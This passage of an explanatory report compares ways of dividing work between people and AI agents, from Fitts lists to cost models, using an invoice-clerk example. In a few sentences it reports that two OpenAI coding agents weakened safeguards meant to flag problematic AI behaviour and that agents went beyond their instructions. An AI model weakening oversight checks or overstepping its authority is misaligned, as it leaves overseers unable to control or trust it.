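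The consequences of failure are missing too. Workers rate importance, but a task can be important because it takes up most of the day or defines the job. Mouchel and colleagues give their models related information, including how much accuracy matters in the occupation and how far workers are responsible for others' health and safety. These ratings apply to the whole occupation, so they are the same for changing a telephone number and changing a bank account.

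At least one older measure did include stakes. Steele and Cruz describe a 2018 rubric by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that rated an activity's suitability for machine learning on 23 factors, one of which was low stakes. All the factors had equal weight, so an activity with very high stakes could still get a good overall score if it did well on the other 22.

Gupta and Kumar object that earlier exposure scores assume AI completes each task separately. An agent can carry work from one task to the next, so they think the need to coordinate a job's tasks no longer protects it from automation. This criticism is reasonable and applies to the invoice job, where one agent could read, match and schedule without handing anything over. To account for this, they multiply each task's score by a factor for how well an agent could do the task within the occupation's normal workflow. The factor starts at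 1 and drops by 25% if the statement contains a word such as "negotiate", or by 30% if it mentions something like certification or diagnosis.

The statement about customer records triggers no reduction, so it gets the full factor of 1. Gupta and Kumar acknowledge that their keywords miss difficulties that a statement only implies. A longer list would catch more of these, but it would still miss a danger that arises from two tasks together, such as a false telephone number that makes it easier to enter false bank details later.

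The links between tasks can also change once a company adopts AI. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. The interviewees were Anthropic's customers, but if they are right, scoring the tasks of the existing job will miss some of the largest gains.

Finally, a task list includes only what someone thought to write down. O*NET does collect additions from workers, professional associations and research on new technology. One recent proposal for medical laboratory technologists is "Conduct blood typing and antibody screening". Laboratories have typed blood for more than a century, so either the list had left it out or a broader statement covered it. Smaller pieces of work are even easier to miss. For example, the clerk in the invoice job regularly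 judges when to let a $4 overcharge go, but that judgment is unlikely to get its own task statement.

### Why economists use the statements anyway

A full task analysis would be a poor basis for comparing occupations, although it would supply much of what O*NET task statements lack. Analysts tend to divide the same job differently. If different people wrote hierarchies for 923 occupations, a reader couldn't tell whether nursing had more steps than bookkeeping because the work was more complicated or because the analyst was more thorough. To decide where to fund retraining, a government needs descriptions written and rated in roughly the same way for every occupation.

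Measures that share a unit can still produce different results. Steele and Cruz compared six published measures of exposure with their own and found marked differences. But when two measures score the same statements, a researcher can trace a disagreement about paralegals, for example, to particular tasks and debate those. Researchers can also use shared statements to compare Claude conversations, GitHub files and expert ratings, which otherwise have little in common.

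The people who build these scores usually interpret them carefully. Mouchel and colleagues state that their index is not the share of an occupation that AI will automate, and that exposure is different from adoption or job loss. The scores' omissions matter most when someone uses a score for a decision it wasn't designed to support, such as what an agent may do without asking.

### Using the scores to decide where to look

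A company with 40 kinds of office job can't analyse all of them at once. It could start with the jobs that have high exposure scores, after checking whether those jobs resemble the official descriptions. It could also use the detailed work activities as a checklist when drafting a hierarchy, since the analyst may have forgotten an activity that appears in similar occupations but not in the draft.

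Low scores are less useful for ruling jobs out. In the November study, the version weighted by Claude use gave an E0 rating to 304 of 1,288 tasks for which people were already using Claude. Most of these 304 tasks involved some drafting or documentation, but other work took up most of the time. An agent could be well worth using for the drafting or documentation even if it would never halve the time for the whole task.

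Once the company has picked a job, the scores are little help in deciding which tasks the agent can do alone. In the worked example, matching an invoice to an order and updating a supplier's record both score 0.5, but the company might reasonably let the agent do all the matching alone and still require approval for changes to bank details.

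## Fitts lists and the comparison of human and machine abilities

An exposure score rates what AI could do with a task, but not how well the person now doing it performs. Human-factors researchers have compared people and machines since 1951, when Paul Fitts and nine other psychologists wrote a research plan for the US Air Navigation Development Board on the future of air traffic control. One chapter lists what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people. Engineers now call any such comparison a *Fitts list*, or MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

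### The 1951 report

*Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951) compares human and machine abilities in 11 statements. Six describe abilities in which people surpassed the machines of the day, including perceiving patterns, improvising and exercising judgment. The other five describe abilities in which machines surpassed people, including repetitive work, computation and doing many things at once.

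The chapter gives a reason for each. A driver can recognise their own car under dust, in any light and from any angle, which no instrument of the time could do. A machine would be limited to the kinds of solution its designer had planned for. Disoriented pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to start levelling the aircraft after being shown their instruments, whereas an autopilot would have reacted much sooner. Fitts and colleagues also described a person doing demanding mental work as essentially a "one-channel computer", able to attend to only one problem at a time.

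Fitts and his colleagues called their list a starting point and asked for research to test it. They warned that nobody could foresee what engineers would build machines to do, and admitted that some of their statements were little better than informed opinion.

Later readers took a rule from the list that the report never states so bluntly. For each function, let h be how well a person performs it and m how well a machine does. Then:

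if m > h, automate the function; otherwise, leave it to a person

The rule doesn't cover functions that neither can do well, and it assumes that one scale fits both performers.

Fitts and colleagues also wanted people's work to be active and interesting, because people with little to do become bored and inattentive. They therefore thought people made poor monitors of automatic equipment, and proposed that machines should monitor people instead. For example, a machine could make it impossible for a controller to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the report, expected some readers to dispute this. The later evidence on approval gates favours Fitts and colleagues, since Anthropic's automatic check caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did.

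### Jordan's objection

In 1963, the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan quoted two engineers, Swain and Wohl, who had concluded that there was still no adequate systematic method for allocating functions. Jordan blamed the practice of comparing human and machine abilities. He accepted that the facts in the published lists were all correct, but objected to how engineers used them.

To compare a person with a machine, an engineer has to describe both in the same terms, which in practice are terms suited to machines, such as speed, force and accuracy. Once engineers have described a function that way, they can in principle build a machine that performs it better than a person. Each improvement in engineering then moves another function to the machine, until the design has no people left in it. Jordan concluded that people and machines are complementary, so the work should not be divided by asking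 which is better.

Fitts had stated much the same paradox in 1962. If psychologists understood how a person performs a function, he reasoned, they would have a mathematical model of it, and engineers could use the model to build a device that did the job as well or better. If engineers couldn't build one, that would show only that psychologists didn't yet understand the function. By then he regarded his own attempt at a list as "trivial and somewhat misleading".

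Both arguments assume that someone must describe a function before a machine can perform it. This was true of most automation in the 1960s but not of language models, which developers train on examples without any theory of how a clerk reads an invoice or words a reply to a supplier. Machines can therefore take over functions that nobody has described exactly, and Jordan's conclusion may come true sooner than his argument suggests. Still, his objection doesn't help a company decide whether an agent should read its invoices.

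### A theory of past decisions

In 2014, Joost de Winter and Dimitra Dodou defended the list as a scientific theory meant to explain and predict which functions engineers automate. They don't recommend it as a design procedure. The theory's main claim is that engineers automate a function when a machine can perform it better than people.

De Winter and Dodou judged the Fitts list by six criteria, including simplicity, plausibility and how well it describes what has happened. It does well on the last. In aviation, robotics and cars, machines have mostly taken over data collection and routine control, while people have kept diagnosis, planning and decisions. More detailed models fit particular cases better but cover fewer cases. One model uses the driver's age, the speed and the curve of the road to calculate when a car should show its driver a message. De Winter and Dodou doubt that its calculations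 would hold outside a laboratory.

They reply to Jordan that the 1951 list includes human abilities, such as judgment, that nobody could describe in mechanical terms, so it never implied that machines could replace people altogether. They also complain that theories of complementarity are hard to prove wrong and can't be used to decide definitively whether to automate a function. Some critics go further than Jordan and reject the question of who does what as part of a "substitution myth", the belief that a machine can take a person's place without changing the rest of the work.

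The defence succeeds on its own terms, but the theory is hard to test on past cases, because anyone who already knows that a machine does a job can easily conclude that the machine does it better. The answer to Jordan has also become weaker, because it relies on machines being unable to do things that language models now do. Even an accurate theory of what engineers have automated would include their mistakes, so the invoice company can't use it to decide what it ought to automate. Yet de Winter and Dodou themselves cite a 1997 review that found the list, or some variant of it, to be the most widely used allocation technique.

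### An opinion survey and a robot experiment

De Winter and Hancock (2015), in *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, surveyed people's views on the list's 11 statements. Respondents thought that machines surpassed people in detection, perception and long-term memory, though the 1951 list had judged people better at all three. De Winter and Hancock add that the original report anticipated some of these disagreements. For instance, Fitts and colleagues noted that engineers could design machines to respond to energy outside the range of human eyes and ears. The survey is good evidence that the list looked dated by 2015, but because it measured opinion, it can't establish in which abilities machines had actually overtaken people.

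In *Fitts' List Revisited*, Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025) had 26 people remove simulated damage from a surface with a rotary tool mounted on a robot arm. The task had two functions, positioning the tool over the damage and pressing it down. Pressing anywhere else caused new damage. Each person tried all four ways of dividing the functions between human and robot, with five trials of each. When the robot did both, the person supervised and could press a button if it strayed.

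| Positions the tool | Presses down | Median time (seconds) | Median new damage (points) | Usefulness (−2 to 2) | Frustration (0 to 100) | Person's own autonomy (1 to 21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 110 | 0 | 0.18 | 24 | 20.5 |
| Person | Robot | 113 | 21 | 1.04 | 29 | 18.5 |
| Robot | Person | 109 | 12,368 | −0.01 | 66 | 6.5 |
| Robot | Robot | 91 | 5,269 | 0.66 | 10 | 4.5 |

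According to the list, the person should position the tool, which takes perception and adaptability, and the robot should supply the steady force. This arrangement caused clearly less new damage and frustration than the reverse and was perceived as clearly more useful, though the times were similar. Mol and colleagues take this as support for Fitts, and it is, at least as a comparison of the two mixed arrangements.

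Neither mixed arrangement was faster or more accurate than a person working alone, though handing over half the task did make the work physically easier. A designer using the list would therefore hand over the better half, but the results did not show that handing over half was worthwhile. The robot was fastest when it did everything, so a designer who cared only about speed would apply the literal rule and leave the person to supervise. That result was partly due to the set-up, because the researchers had tuned the robot to work near the limit of what a person could physically achieve. They had also programmed it to stray at fixed points so that the supervisor would have errors to catch, which may explain much of the new damage in the last row.

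The robot's positioning caused the most trouble when a person had to press along a path the robot had chosen. When the robot did both the positioning and the pressing, there was significantly less new damage and far less frustration. The difficulty seems to have come from dividing the two functions between robot and person, which nobody could have predicted by comparing them on one function at a time. The study was short, used simulated damage and included only four women, so it is weak evidence about a year of such work in a factory.

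### The statements in late 2026

The comparison looks different again when the machine is an AI agent.

| Ability | Better in 1951 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | People | Reversed. Sensors can register single photons |
| Perceiving patterns | People | Reversed for much office work, such as reading documents and screens |
| Improvising | People | No general winner. Agents choose and revise their own steps |
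| Storing much information for long periods and recalling what is relevant | People | Reversed for anything on file, but not for what nobody wrote down |
| Reasoning inductively | People | Reversed where there is plenty of data to learn from |
| Exercising judgment | People | Varies from task to task |
| Responding quickly and applying smooth force | Machines | Unchanged for conventional machines. Agents are often slower than people |
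| Doing repetitive work | Machines | Unchanged for conventional software. Agents are less uniform |
| Storing information briefly, then erasing it | Machines | Unchanged between sessions, but not within one |
| Reasoning deductively and computing | Machines | Unchanged, especially when the agent can run ordinary software |
| Doing many things at once | Machines | Unchanged |

The reversals in perception and induction go furthest beyond what Fitts and colleagues knew. In 1951, nobody had built a machine that could reason inductively, but machine learning now does so routinely by deriving general rules from examples. In perception, GPT-6 Astra works from screenshots and beats the human reference score on OSWorld's desktop tasks.

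Improvising is harder to score. In 1951 it was given to people on the grounds that a machine tries only what its designer planned, but that reason doesn't apply to an agent that writes its own to-do list. This flexibility also lets an agent go beyond its instructions, as many of the agents in Mittal and colleagues' collection did. So although improvising would count in the machine's favour on a Fitts list, it also gives whoever sets the agent's authority a reason to impose tighter limits.

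Agents lack some of the advantages that machines traditionally had over people. An agent that takes a minute and a half over a desktop task is much slower than an autopilot, or than a pilot who needs 1.55 seconds. The same instructions can produce different results on different runs, whereas a conventional program adds up the lines of an invoice the same way every time. Agents also erase information only partially. A new session starts with nothing from the last one unless someone has saved it, but within a session a misleading sentence in a supplier's email stays in the record that the model rereads at every step. The invoice company therefore has three candidates for each function (clerk, agent and conventional software), and a two-column list leaves one of them out.

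The human limit in the last row makes it awkward to supervise several agents at once. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, found that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's platform for agents, manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. The agents can work in parallel, but their supervisor still has roughly one channel. In 1951, Fitts and colleagues saw no way around that limit except adding more people.

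Any such table will also go out of date quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. A company could date its table and name the model tested, but it would have to redo the tests with each new model.

### Large differences within one kind of work

Even an up-to-date list would be too general, because agents' success rates vary by task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well the company's coding agents do its own research work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that between August and mid-October the agents succeeded without human intervention 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems. The figure was 25% when they wrote code for inference and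 serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

It is hard to see how a Fitts list could have predicted this result. Watching a training run means noticing an unusual pattern and judging whether it matters, and the 1951 list assigns both abilities to people. Writing serving code takes a great deal of deduction, which the list assigns to machines. With the tasks described this way, the list predicts the opposite of what happened. But monitoring can also be described as repetitive, and writing good code as a matter of judgment, and then the list fits. Because the list can fit either result, depending on how someone describes the work, it is little use for deciding what to delegate.

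OpenAI's estimates include no human success rate for the same tasks, so the two rates don't show that agents are better than people at monitoring or worse at coding. The estimates also count only work completed without intervention. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the agents as failing 75% of the inference coding tasks, which is probably too harsh, since a person may have helped an agent finish some of them. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security) reports that more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one intervention.

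The rates also change quickly. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, unaided success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they gave the agents, so part of the rise could reflect better delegation. This makes the figures a poor guide to how the agents would perform on other people's tasks.

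None of these figures measures whether an agent stays within its authority. EconoTimes also reports that two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. An agent could have an excellent success rate at coding and still weaken such safeguards.

### The literal rule applied to the invoice job

To apply the rule, the company has to decide which abilities each part of the job mainly needs. The last column applies if the agent has done well in tests on the company's own invoices.

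| Part | Main abilities | Under the 1951 list | With a capable agent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the invoice | Perceiving patterns | Person | Agent |
| 2. Match it to an order | Repetitive work, deduction | Machine | Agent |
| 3. Settle mismatches by email | Improvising, judgment | Person | Agent, for most suppliers |
| 4. Update supplier records | Repetitive work | Machine | Agent |
| 5. Schedule payment | Computation | Machine | Agent |

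The company has almost nothing left for the clerk to do, roughly as Jordan predicted. Part 4, which includes changes of bank details, goes to the machine under both versions of the list because typing digits is routine work. Errors in these changes are costly, but a comparison of abilities doesn't take that cost into account.

This omission can mislead the company in either direction. Suppose the clerk misreads 1% of invoices and the agent 2%. The rule assigns the reading to the clerk. But if a misreading costs $5, the clerk's greater accuracy saves five cents an invoice, while the clerk's time to type the fields costs about 71 cents. The company should therefore use the agent unless it costs more than about 66 cents an invoice to run.

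Now suppose the clerk gets 1% of bank changes wrong and the agent 0.5%, with each error losing $20,000. Using the agent cuts the expected loss per change from $200 to $100. The rule assigns each function to a single performer, so it would give the changes to the agent alone. Yet a $4 review by the clerk would pay for itself if it caught more than 4% of the agent's errors, so the best arrangement includes the clerk, even though the clerk makes more errors than the agent. Structured allocation procedures extend the list partly to account for such costs.

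The comparison doesn't cover who is accountable for the outcome. Fitts and colleagues write about dividing "responsibility" between men and machines, but they mostly mean who does the work. Someone at the company still has to answer for each payment, however well the agent did in tests.

That person then has to check the agent's work, a function the table doesn't list. Applying the rule literally has taken away the clerk's active tasks and left the clerk watching an automatic system for rare errors. Fitts and colleagues called monitoring one of the worst kinds of work for keeping a person alert, so a company that follows their list literally creates a job that the same chapter advises against.

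The checking may also get worse over the years. The 1951 report warned that pilots who rely on an autopilot may lose skill in flying by hand. It also described new flight progress boards that hid the controller's work from assistants, who had been learning the job by watching, so the aviation authority faced having to open special schools to train them. A junior clerk who never sees how the agent settles a mismatch will also learn little about the suppliers, and in a few years the company may have nobody who can recognize a bad settlement.

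## Structured procedures for allocating functions

Researchers have published many procedures that refine the literal Fitts rule, but design teams have been slow to use them. Price and Pulliam, in *The Allocation of Functions in Man-Machine Systems*, describe a study for the US Department of Defense, whose regulations required designers to allocate functions as a step in the design cycle. They searched the research literature and the histories of recent procurements and found no system whose designers had allocated functions systematically throughout. They blamed the lack of a recognised method, and their company set out to develop one for nuclear control rooms.

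### Price's decision matrix

The best-known part of that method is a matrix that Price published in 1985. Pulliam, Price and colleagues had already described it in a 1983 report for the NRC, *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions*. Each function gets two scores, one for how well a person would perform it and one for how well a machine would. A function can score well on both, like slowly sorting objects by size, or badly on both, like weighing many competing values.

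| Where the function falls | What the team does |
|---|---|
| Only a machine is acceptable | Automates it |
| Only a person is acceptable | Gives it to a person |
| Neither is acceptable | Redesigns it, or keeps it as a last resort |
| Both are acceptable, machine clearly better | Normally automates it |
| Both are acceptable, person clearly better | Normally gives it to a person |
| Both are acceptable, little difference | Decides on cost, workers' preferences or past experience |

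The axes have no numbers. Pulliam and colleagues left the scoring to expert judgment because they thought earlier methods had failed partly by requiring nonexistent data on human mental performance.

The team starts with a list of functions, a provisional engineering design and records of how similar systems have performed. It includes engineers and human-factors specialists. The chair, ideally an experienced engineering psychologist from outside both design groups, makes the final decision on each function after a few minutes' discussion. The full procedure has 19 steps, which come down to seven questions:

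1. Must a machine do this, because of danger, human limits, law or safety policy?
2. Must a person do it, because of law, a labour agreement or the need to keep basic policy in human hands?
3. Do parts of it need different treatment? If so, the team splits it and starts again.
4. Is either the machine or the person clearly better?
5. Could they share it, for example with a machine monitoring and a person deciding?
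6. Would any of the remaining tasks give the operators useful work?
7. Do cost, consistency or preference settle the rest?

The result is a provisional allocation, recorded with its reasons and any important disagreements. It also specifies what automated help people will get and what control they will keep over the automated functions. After being deliberately lenient in proposing the allocation, the team tests it strictly. The six tests cover people's ability to meet the technical demands, stress and working conditions, cost, training and staffing, whether operators can keep track of the plant, and job satisfaction. A function that fails any test goes back for redesign.

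Idaho National Laboratory (2024) still lists the method among the nuclear industry's guidance on allocation. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, has published another allocation method, which plant owners can also use to examine existing allocations.

### The invoice job in the matrix

Suppose the invoice company's tests have gone well and the company now places the five operations in the matrix. It has to split operation 4 at the third question, because postal addresses and bank details need different treatment.

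| Operation | Person | Agent | Region | Allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the invoice | Good, slow | Good | Machine preferred, once cost counts | Agent |
| 2. Match it to an order | Good, slow | Very good | Machine preferred | Agent |
| 3. Settle mismatches | Good | Good for most suppliers | Little difference | Undecided |
| 4a. Update postal addresses | Good | Good | Little difference | Agent, on cost |
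| 4b. Update bank details | 1% wrong | 0.5% wrong | Person mandatory for the confirmation | Clerk confirms, agent prepares |
| 5. Schedule payment | Good | Very good | Machine preferred | Agent |

The result differs most from the Fitts list on bank details. If the company considered only error rates, it would assign them to the agent. Instead, at the second question, it applies a rule that a person must confirm every change. The matrix doesn't produce that rule, so the company has to bring it to the meeting, as a nuclear plant's designers would bring a regulation.

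Operation 3 could be assigned to either the agent or the clerk. If the team decides by cost, the agent gets it and the clerk handles only confirmation calls and whatever the agent refers. But the team reaches the sixth question before it considers cost, and at that point someone could argue for keeping the clerk familiar with the suppliers. A company that uses the matrix without the questions would miss that argument.

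### Stages and levels of automation

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a different procedure in 2000, which divides a function into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. The designer then chooses a level of automation for each stage. For decisions, they use a ten-point scale. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it also carries out the suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless a person vetoes it within a set time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, and at level 10 it decides and acts without human involvement.

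An approval gate is therefore level 5, and only for the deciding stage. The company could choose quite different levels for the other stages:

| Stage | Change of bank details | Small price mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire information | High: agent gathers the request, the record and past emails | High: agent opens the invoice and order |
| Analyse it | High: agent points out that the telephone number changed last week | High: agent finds the likely cause |
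| Decide | Low: clerk decides after calling the known contact | Level 7: agent decides, then informs the clerk |
| Carry it out | Low: clerk types the number the contact reads out | High: agent sends the email |

The designer next checks the draft for four likely effects on people that Parasuraman and colleagues identify, which are mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. If any of them looks bad, the designer changes the level of automation and checks again. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious a wrong outcome would be. Parasuraman and colleagues favoured high automation of decisions only where the risk was low. The procedure produces a level for each stage, which is more informative than a single choice between person and machine.

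However, the procedure has no common unit for comparing the four effects. If moving from level 5 to level 7 saves the clerk ten hours a month but leaves the clerk less aware of what suppliers are disputing, the designer still has to decide whether the time saved is worth the lost awareness.

### Comparing expected values

Sheridan and Parasuraman put everything into one unit in a short paper, also from 2000. It covers a narrower problem, which is whether a person or a machine should be the one to detect failures. The analyst needs to know how often each of them misses a real failure and how often each raises a false alarm. The other inputs are the share q of cases that really are failures and the costs of the two kinds of mistake. In slightly simplified notation, the machine should have the job if

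q · [m(person) − m(machine)] · C(miss) + (1 − q) · [f(person) − f(machine)] · C(false) > 0

Here m is the miss rate, f is the false-alarm rate, and each C is how much worse the corresponding mistake is than the correct response.

Suppose the company is choosing between the clerk and checking software to screen changes of bank details, of which 0.5% are wrong. A missed error costs $20,000, and refusing a good change costs $30. The clerk misses 20% of errors and refuses 14% of good changes, while the software misses 40% and refuses 2%. The first term is 0.005 × (0.20 − 0.40) × $20,000, or −$20. The second is 0.995 × (0.14 − 0.02) × $30, or about $3.60. The sum is negative, so the clerk should do the screening.

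That conclusion depends almost entirely on the clerk's miss rate. If the clerk misses more than about 36% of errors, the software should do it. For comparison, Anthropic's testers missed 86% of dangerous commands. The formula is still useful for identifying which number the company should measure first.

The comparison also omits the option of using both the clerk and the software. If they make mistakes independently and either can stop a change, together they miss 8% of errors. The expected cost of mistakes is then about $13 per change, compared with $24 for the clerk alone and $41 for the software alone, before counting the clerk's time. Assuming independence favors using both, since a convincing forgery may fool both, but their combined expected cost of mistakes would still be lower even if a fair number of their mistakes overlapped.

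### What is left for the clerk

Each of these procedures can produce a *leftover allocation*, in which people get whatever the designers couldn't automate. Lisanne Bainbridge described the result in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about industrial process control. She argued that designers automate because they regard the operator as unreliable, then rely on the same operator for the tasks they couldn't automate. Those tasks are mainly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skill and recent knowledge of the process, which both fade when the operator seldom does the work. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

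Pulliam and colleagues give the example of an automatic device that keeps the coolant in a reactor at a set level. When a small leak begins, the device works as its designers intended and makes up the loss from the reserves, so the operator doesn't notice the leak. Eventually an alarm sounds, and the operator calls for more coolant from the reserves without realising that they are already empty.

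An agent could conceal trouble with a supplier in the same way. If a supplier starts sending short deliveries, the agent may obtain a credit note for each one and close the case. The clerk sees none of this until the supplier stops delivering altogether and the clerk has to find a replacement.

*Ironies of Generative AI* (Simkute, Tankelevitch et al., 2024) finds the same pattern in studies of people working with language models. People shift from producing text or code to evaluating it, and they often understand the output less well than if they had written it. In one reviewed study, programmers using the coding assistant Copilot failed to finish their tasks more often than programmers with ordinary autocomplete, and were no faster when they did finish. That result is weak evidence about productivity today, since current agents can do far more than the Copilot of 2022. The shift towards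 evaluation has gone further since then, because people now receive whole pieces of finished work.

The volume of output matters too. Simkute and colleagues cite stock traders whose job changed from making trades to monitoring them. The traders couldn't follow the trades in real time, so they watched at a more general level and missed more trades. A clerk facing 1,000 finished invoices would probably also start looking at totals instead of individual invoices.

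Automation also tends to make easy work easier and hard work harder. Suppose the company has 100 mismatches a month, of which 90 take the clerk 5 minutes each and 10 take 40 minutes each. If the agent settles the 90 easy ones, the clerk keeps the 10 hard ones and needs perhaps 10 more minutes on each to read what the agent has already told the supplier. The clerk's total falls from 850 minutes to 500. The agent handles 90% of the cases but saves only 41% of the clerk's time, and the clerk's average case takes nearly six times as long as before. If a manager cut the clerk's hours by 90%, unresolved cases would pile up.

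### Allocating with the people who do the work

Chris Clegg, Patrick Waterson and their colleagues at the University of Sheffield developed a method for preventing leftover jobs. It is *sociotechnical*, meaning that designers plan the technology and the organisation of the work together. In the version published in 2002, the people who will use the system take part in the allocation. They begin with a description of the work and its purpose and decide how to organise it as a whole. They then allocate tasks among people, and only afterwards between people and machines. At each stage they apply criteria that cover job quality and the organisation's needs as well as the technology. The method produces a set of jobs and a list of what the machines will do.

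*Function allocation in complex systems*, a later paper in the same tradition, adds that allocation should be an explicit, evidence-based stage early in design, and that its choices should be treated as questions of risk. The Usability Body of Knowledge, a reference site for designers, describes a related procedure. The team evaluates a provisional allocation partly by job satisfaction, well-being and acceptance, then revises it and evaluates it again.

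At the invoice company, the meeting would include the clerk, a buyer, the accountant and the warehouse manager. They might well change the allocation before anyone mentioned the agent. For instance, price disputes above a certain size could go to the buyer, who negotiated the prices, instead of the clerk. Price's team would be less likely to consider this, because it mainly chooses between a person and a machine.

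The group could also divide the work by supplier. Under the matrix, the agent reads every invoice and the clerk gets the exceptions from all the suppliers, few of whom the clerk still knows. Instead, the clerk could take the ten most important suppliers, with about 100 invoices a month, and handle their invoices from first reading to scheduled payment. The agent would handle the other 900 and help with the 100 on request. The clerk would still confirm all changes of bank details, but would now get regular practice and have a current idea of what a normal invoice looks like.

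This arrangement costs more. The clerk's 100 invoices take 10 minutes each, which at $40 an hour comes to about $667 a month. The company would recover that if the clerk's better knowledge prevented one misdirected payment of $20,000 every two and a half years. Nobody can be confident that it would, but a rival allocation that treats the clerk's knowledge as free also rests on an assumption.

A participatory method doesn't determine whose interests prevail when the clerk wants to keep interesting work and the finance director wants to cut the cost. If the director has already decided to eliminate the clerk's post, the meeting will only make the decision look more legitimate.

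### Five requirements for an allocation

Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett instead start from a proposed allocation and set out five requirements for it. Each party must be able to perform each of its assigned functions individually and all of them together. The allocation must also require only reasonable teamwork, suit the way the work unfolds over time, and result from deliberate decisions.

The invoice company's plan could fail because of when cases arrive, even though the clerk's monthly workload looks manageable. Suppose the agent refers 50 cases a month to the clerk and each takes 20 minutes, which makes about 17 hours of work. If 40 of them arrive in the last two working days, when suppliers send their month-end invoices, the clerk has more than 13 hours of exceptions to fit into 16 working hours, on top of any bank changes. Teamwork also matters, because an agent that stops to ask about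 each case as it comes up may interrupt the clerk 50 times, whereas one that collects its questions could ask them in a few batches. The company may also need to change the allocation at busy times, which none of the fixed divisions above allows for.

A company can easily violate the requirement to allocate functions deliberately when it uses an agent. If someone connects the agent to the supplier database to look up order numbers and the agent also starts editing records, the company has allocated record editing to the agent without anyone deciding to.

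### Cost, risk and enjoyment in 2026

Two papers from 2026 treat the choice between a person and an AI system more formally. Banerjee and Singh (2026), in *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, model a company that assigns each task to whichever performer has the lower cost after adjusting for risk. The risk includes unreliable work, breaches of regulations and damage to reputation. They assume that as a task demands more skill, the cost of AI rises no faster than the cost of people. In outline, the AI system gets the task if

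T/n + M + R(AI) < W + R(person)

where T is the fixed cost of developing the system, n is how many times it is deployed, M is the running cost, W is the cost of the person's labour and each R is a cost of risk.

Because of the T/n term, the choice between agent and clerk can depend on the number of invoices. Suppose, stretching the model to a single company, that setting up the agent to read invoices costs $12,000, and each reading then costs $0.10 to run and $0.10 in expected errors. The clerk costs $0.71 in time and $0.05 in errors per invoice. Over 12,000 invoices, the agent costs $1.20 each and the clerk $0.76, so the clerk should keep the work. Over 24,000, the agent costs $0.70 each and should take over, even though it reads no better than before. Banerjee and Singh show that a company following such a rule can switch abruptly from people to AI, and that differences in risk between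 tasks can keep people in some roles permanently.

They describe their results as conditional on their assumptions, and deliberately leave out behavioural, political and legal responses. For the invoice company, the more serious limitation is that the model compares a human employee with an AI agent, while the best arrangement for bank details uses both. Adding R to the cost also treats a ruinous loss as an ordinary expense, the same weakness expected loss had in decisions about approval gates.

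The model doesn't account for whether people enjoy the work. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, tested how much enjoyment matters to people who allocate tasks. They had 800 participants play a manager who assigns projects either to an AI system or to a human worker. Participants saw how accurate each was expected to be on a project and how much the worker would enjoy it compared with their alternative task. The researchers then calculated an exchange rate, the number of points of enjoyment needed to offset one point of accuracy.

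| Condition | Enjoyment points per point of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Stakes not stated | 3.5 |
| Low stakes | 3.0 |
| Medium stakes | 4.0 |
| High stakes | 6.1 |

So if the agent is five percentage points more accurate than the clerk at resolving mismatches, a typical participant would still choose the clerk if the clerk's enjoyment of the work exceeded about 15 points at low stakes, or 31 at high stakes. Participants also gave more weight to sparing the worker an unpleasant task than to giving them a pleasant one, except when the stakes were low.

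Participants made these choices about imaginary workers, whose enjoyment was shown on screen as a number. A real manager would have to ask workers how much they enjoy a task, and would also see the wage bill. The study describes what people choose, and Collins and colleagues decline to recommend how much accuracy to give up for enjoyment. Still, the results are evidence that many people don't think accuracy alone should determine the allocation. They also support listing job quality explicitly among the criteria, since managers may be weighing it anyway.

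The researchers gave the same choices to 21 language models. At high stakes, 19 weighted accuracy more heavily than people did, and five never let enjoyment override it. At low stakes, 17 gave enjoyment more weight than people did. A company that asks a model to draft its allocation is therefore also choosing a tradeoff between accuracy and enjoyment, which may differ a good deal from the one its managers or another model would make.

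### Do the procedures work?

The evidence is limited. Pulliam and colleagues tried part of their method on the ventilation controls of a prototypical reactor. A panel applied three of the six tests to five functions and found significant problems in seven of the 15 combinations. Some findings were specific enough to act on, such as that operators didn't understand the cooling system well, which led the panel to recommend that they intervene more often during normal running. But the panel had no way to calibrate how serious each problem was, and a plant engineer disputed one of the findings. Pulliam and colleagues concluded that they had not shown that the method was ready for regulators to use.

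The preliminary evaluation of the 2002 sociotechnical method relied on the views of people who attended a workshop on redesigning part of a naval command system. Their views matter because people won't use a method they dislike, but those views don't show that the new design worked better.

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) tested an allocation in which a computer located and identified targets while the pilot kept control of releasing the weapon. People responded faster on a monitoring task under this arrangement than under full automation. This result is encouraging for a clerk who keeps the final decision on bank details, although staying alert in a simulated cockpit differs from staying alert through a year of office work.

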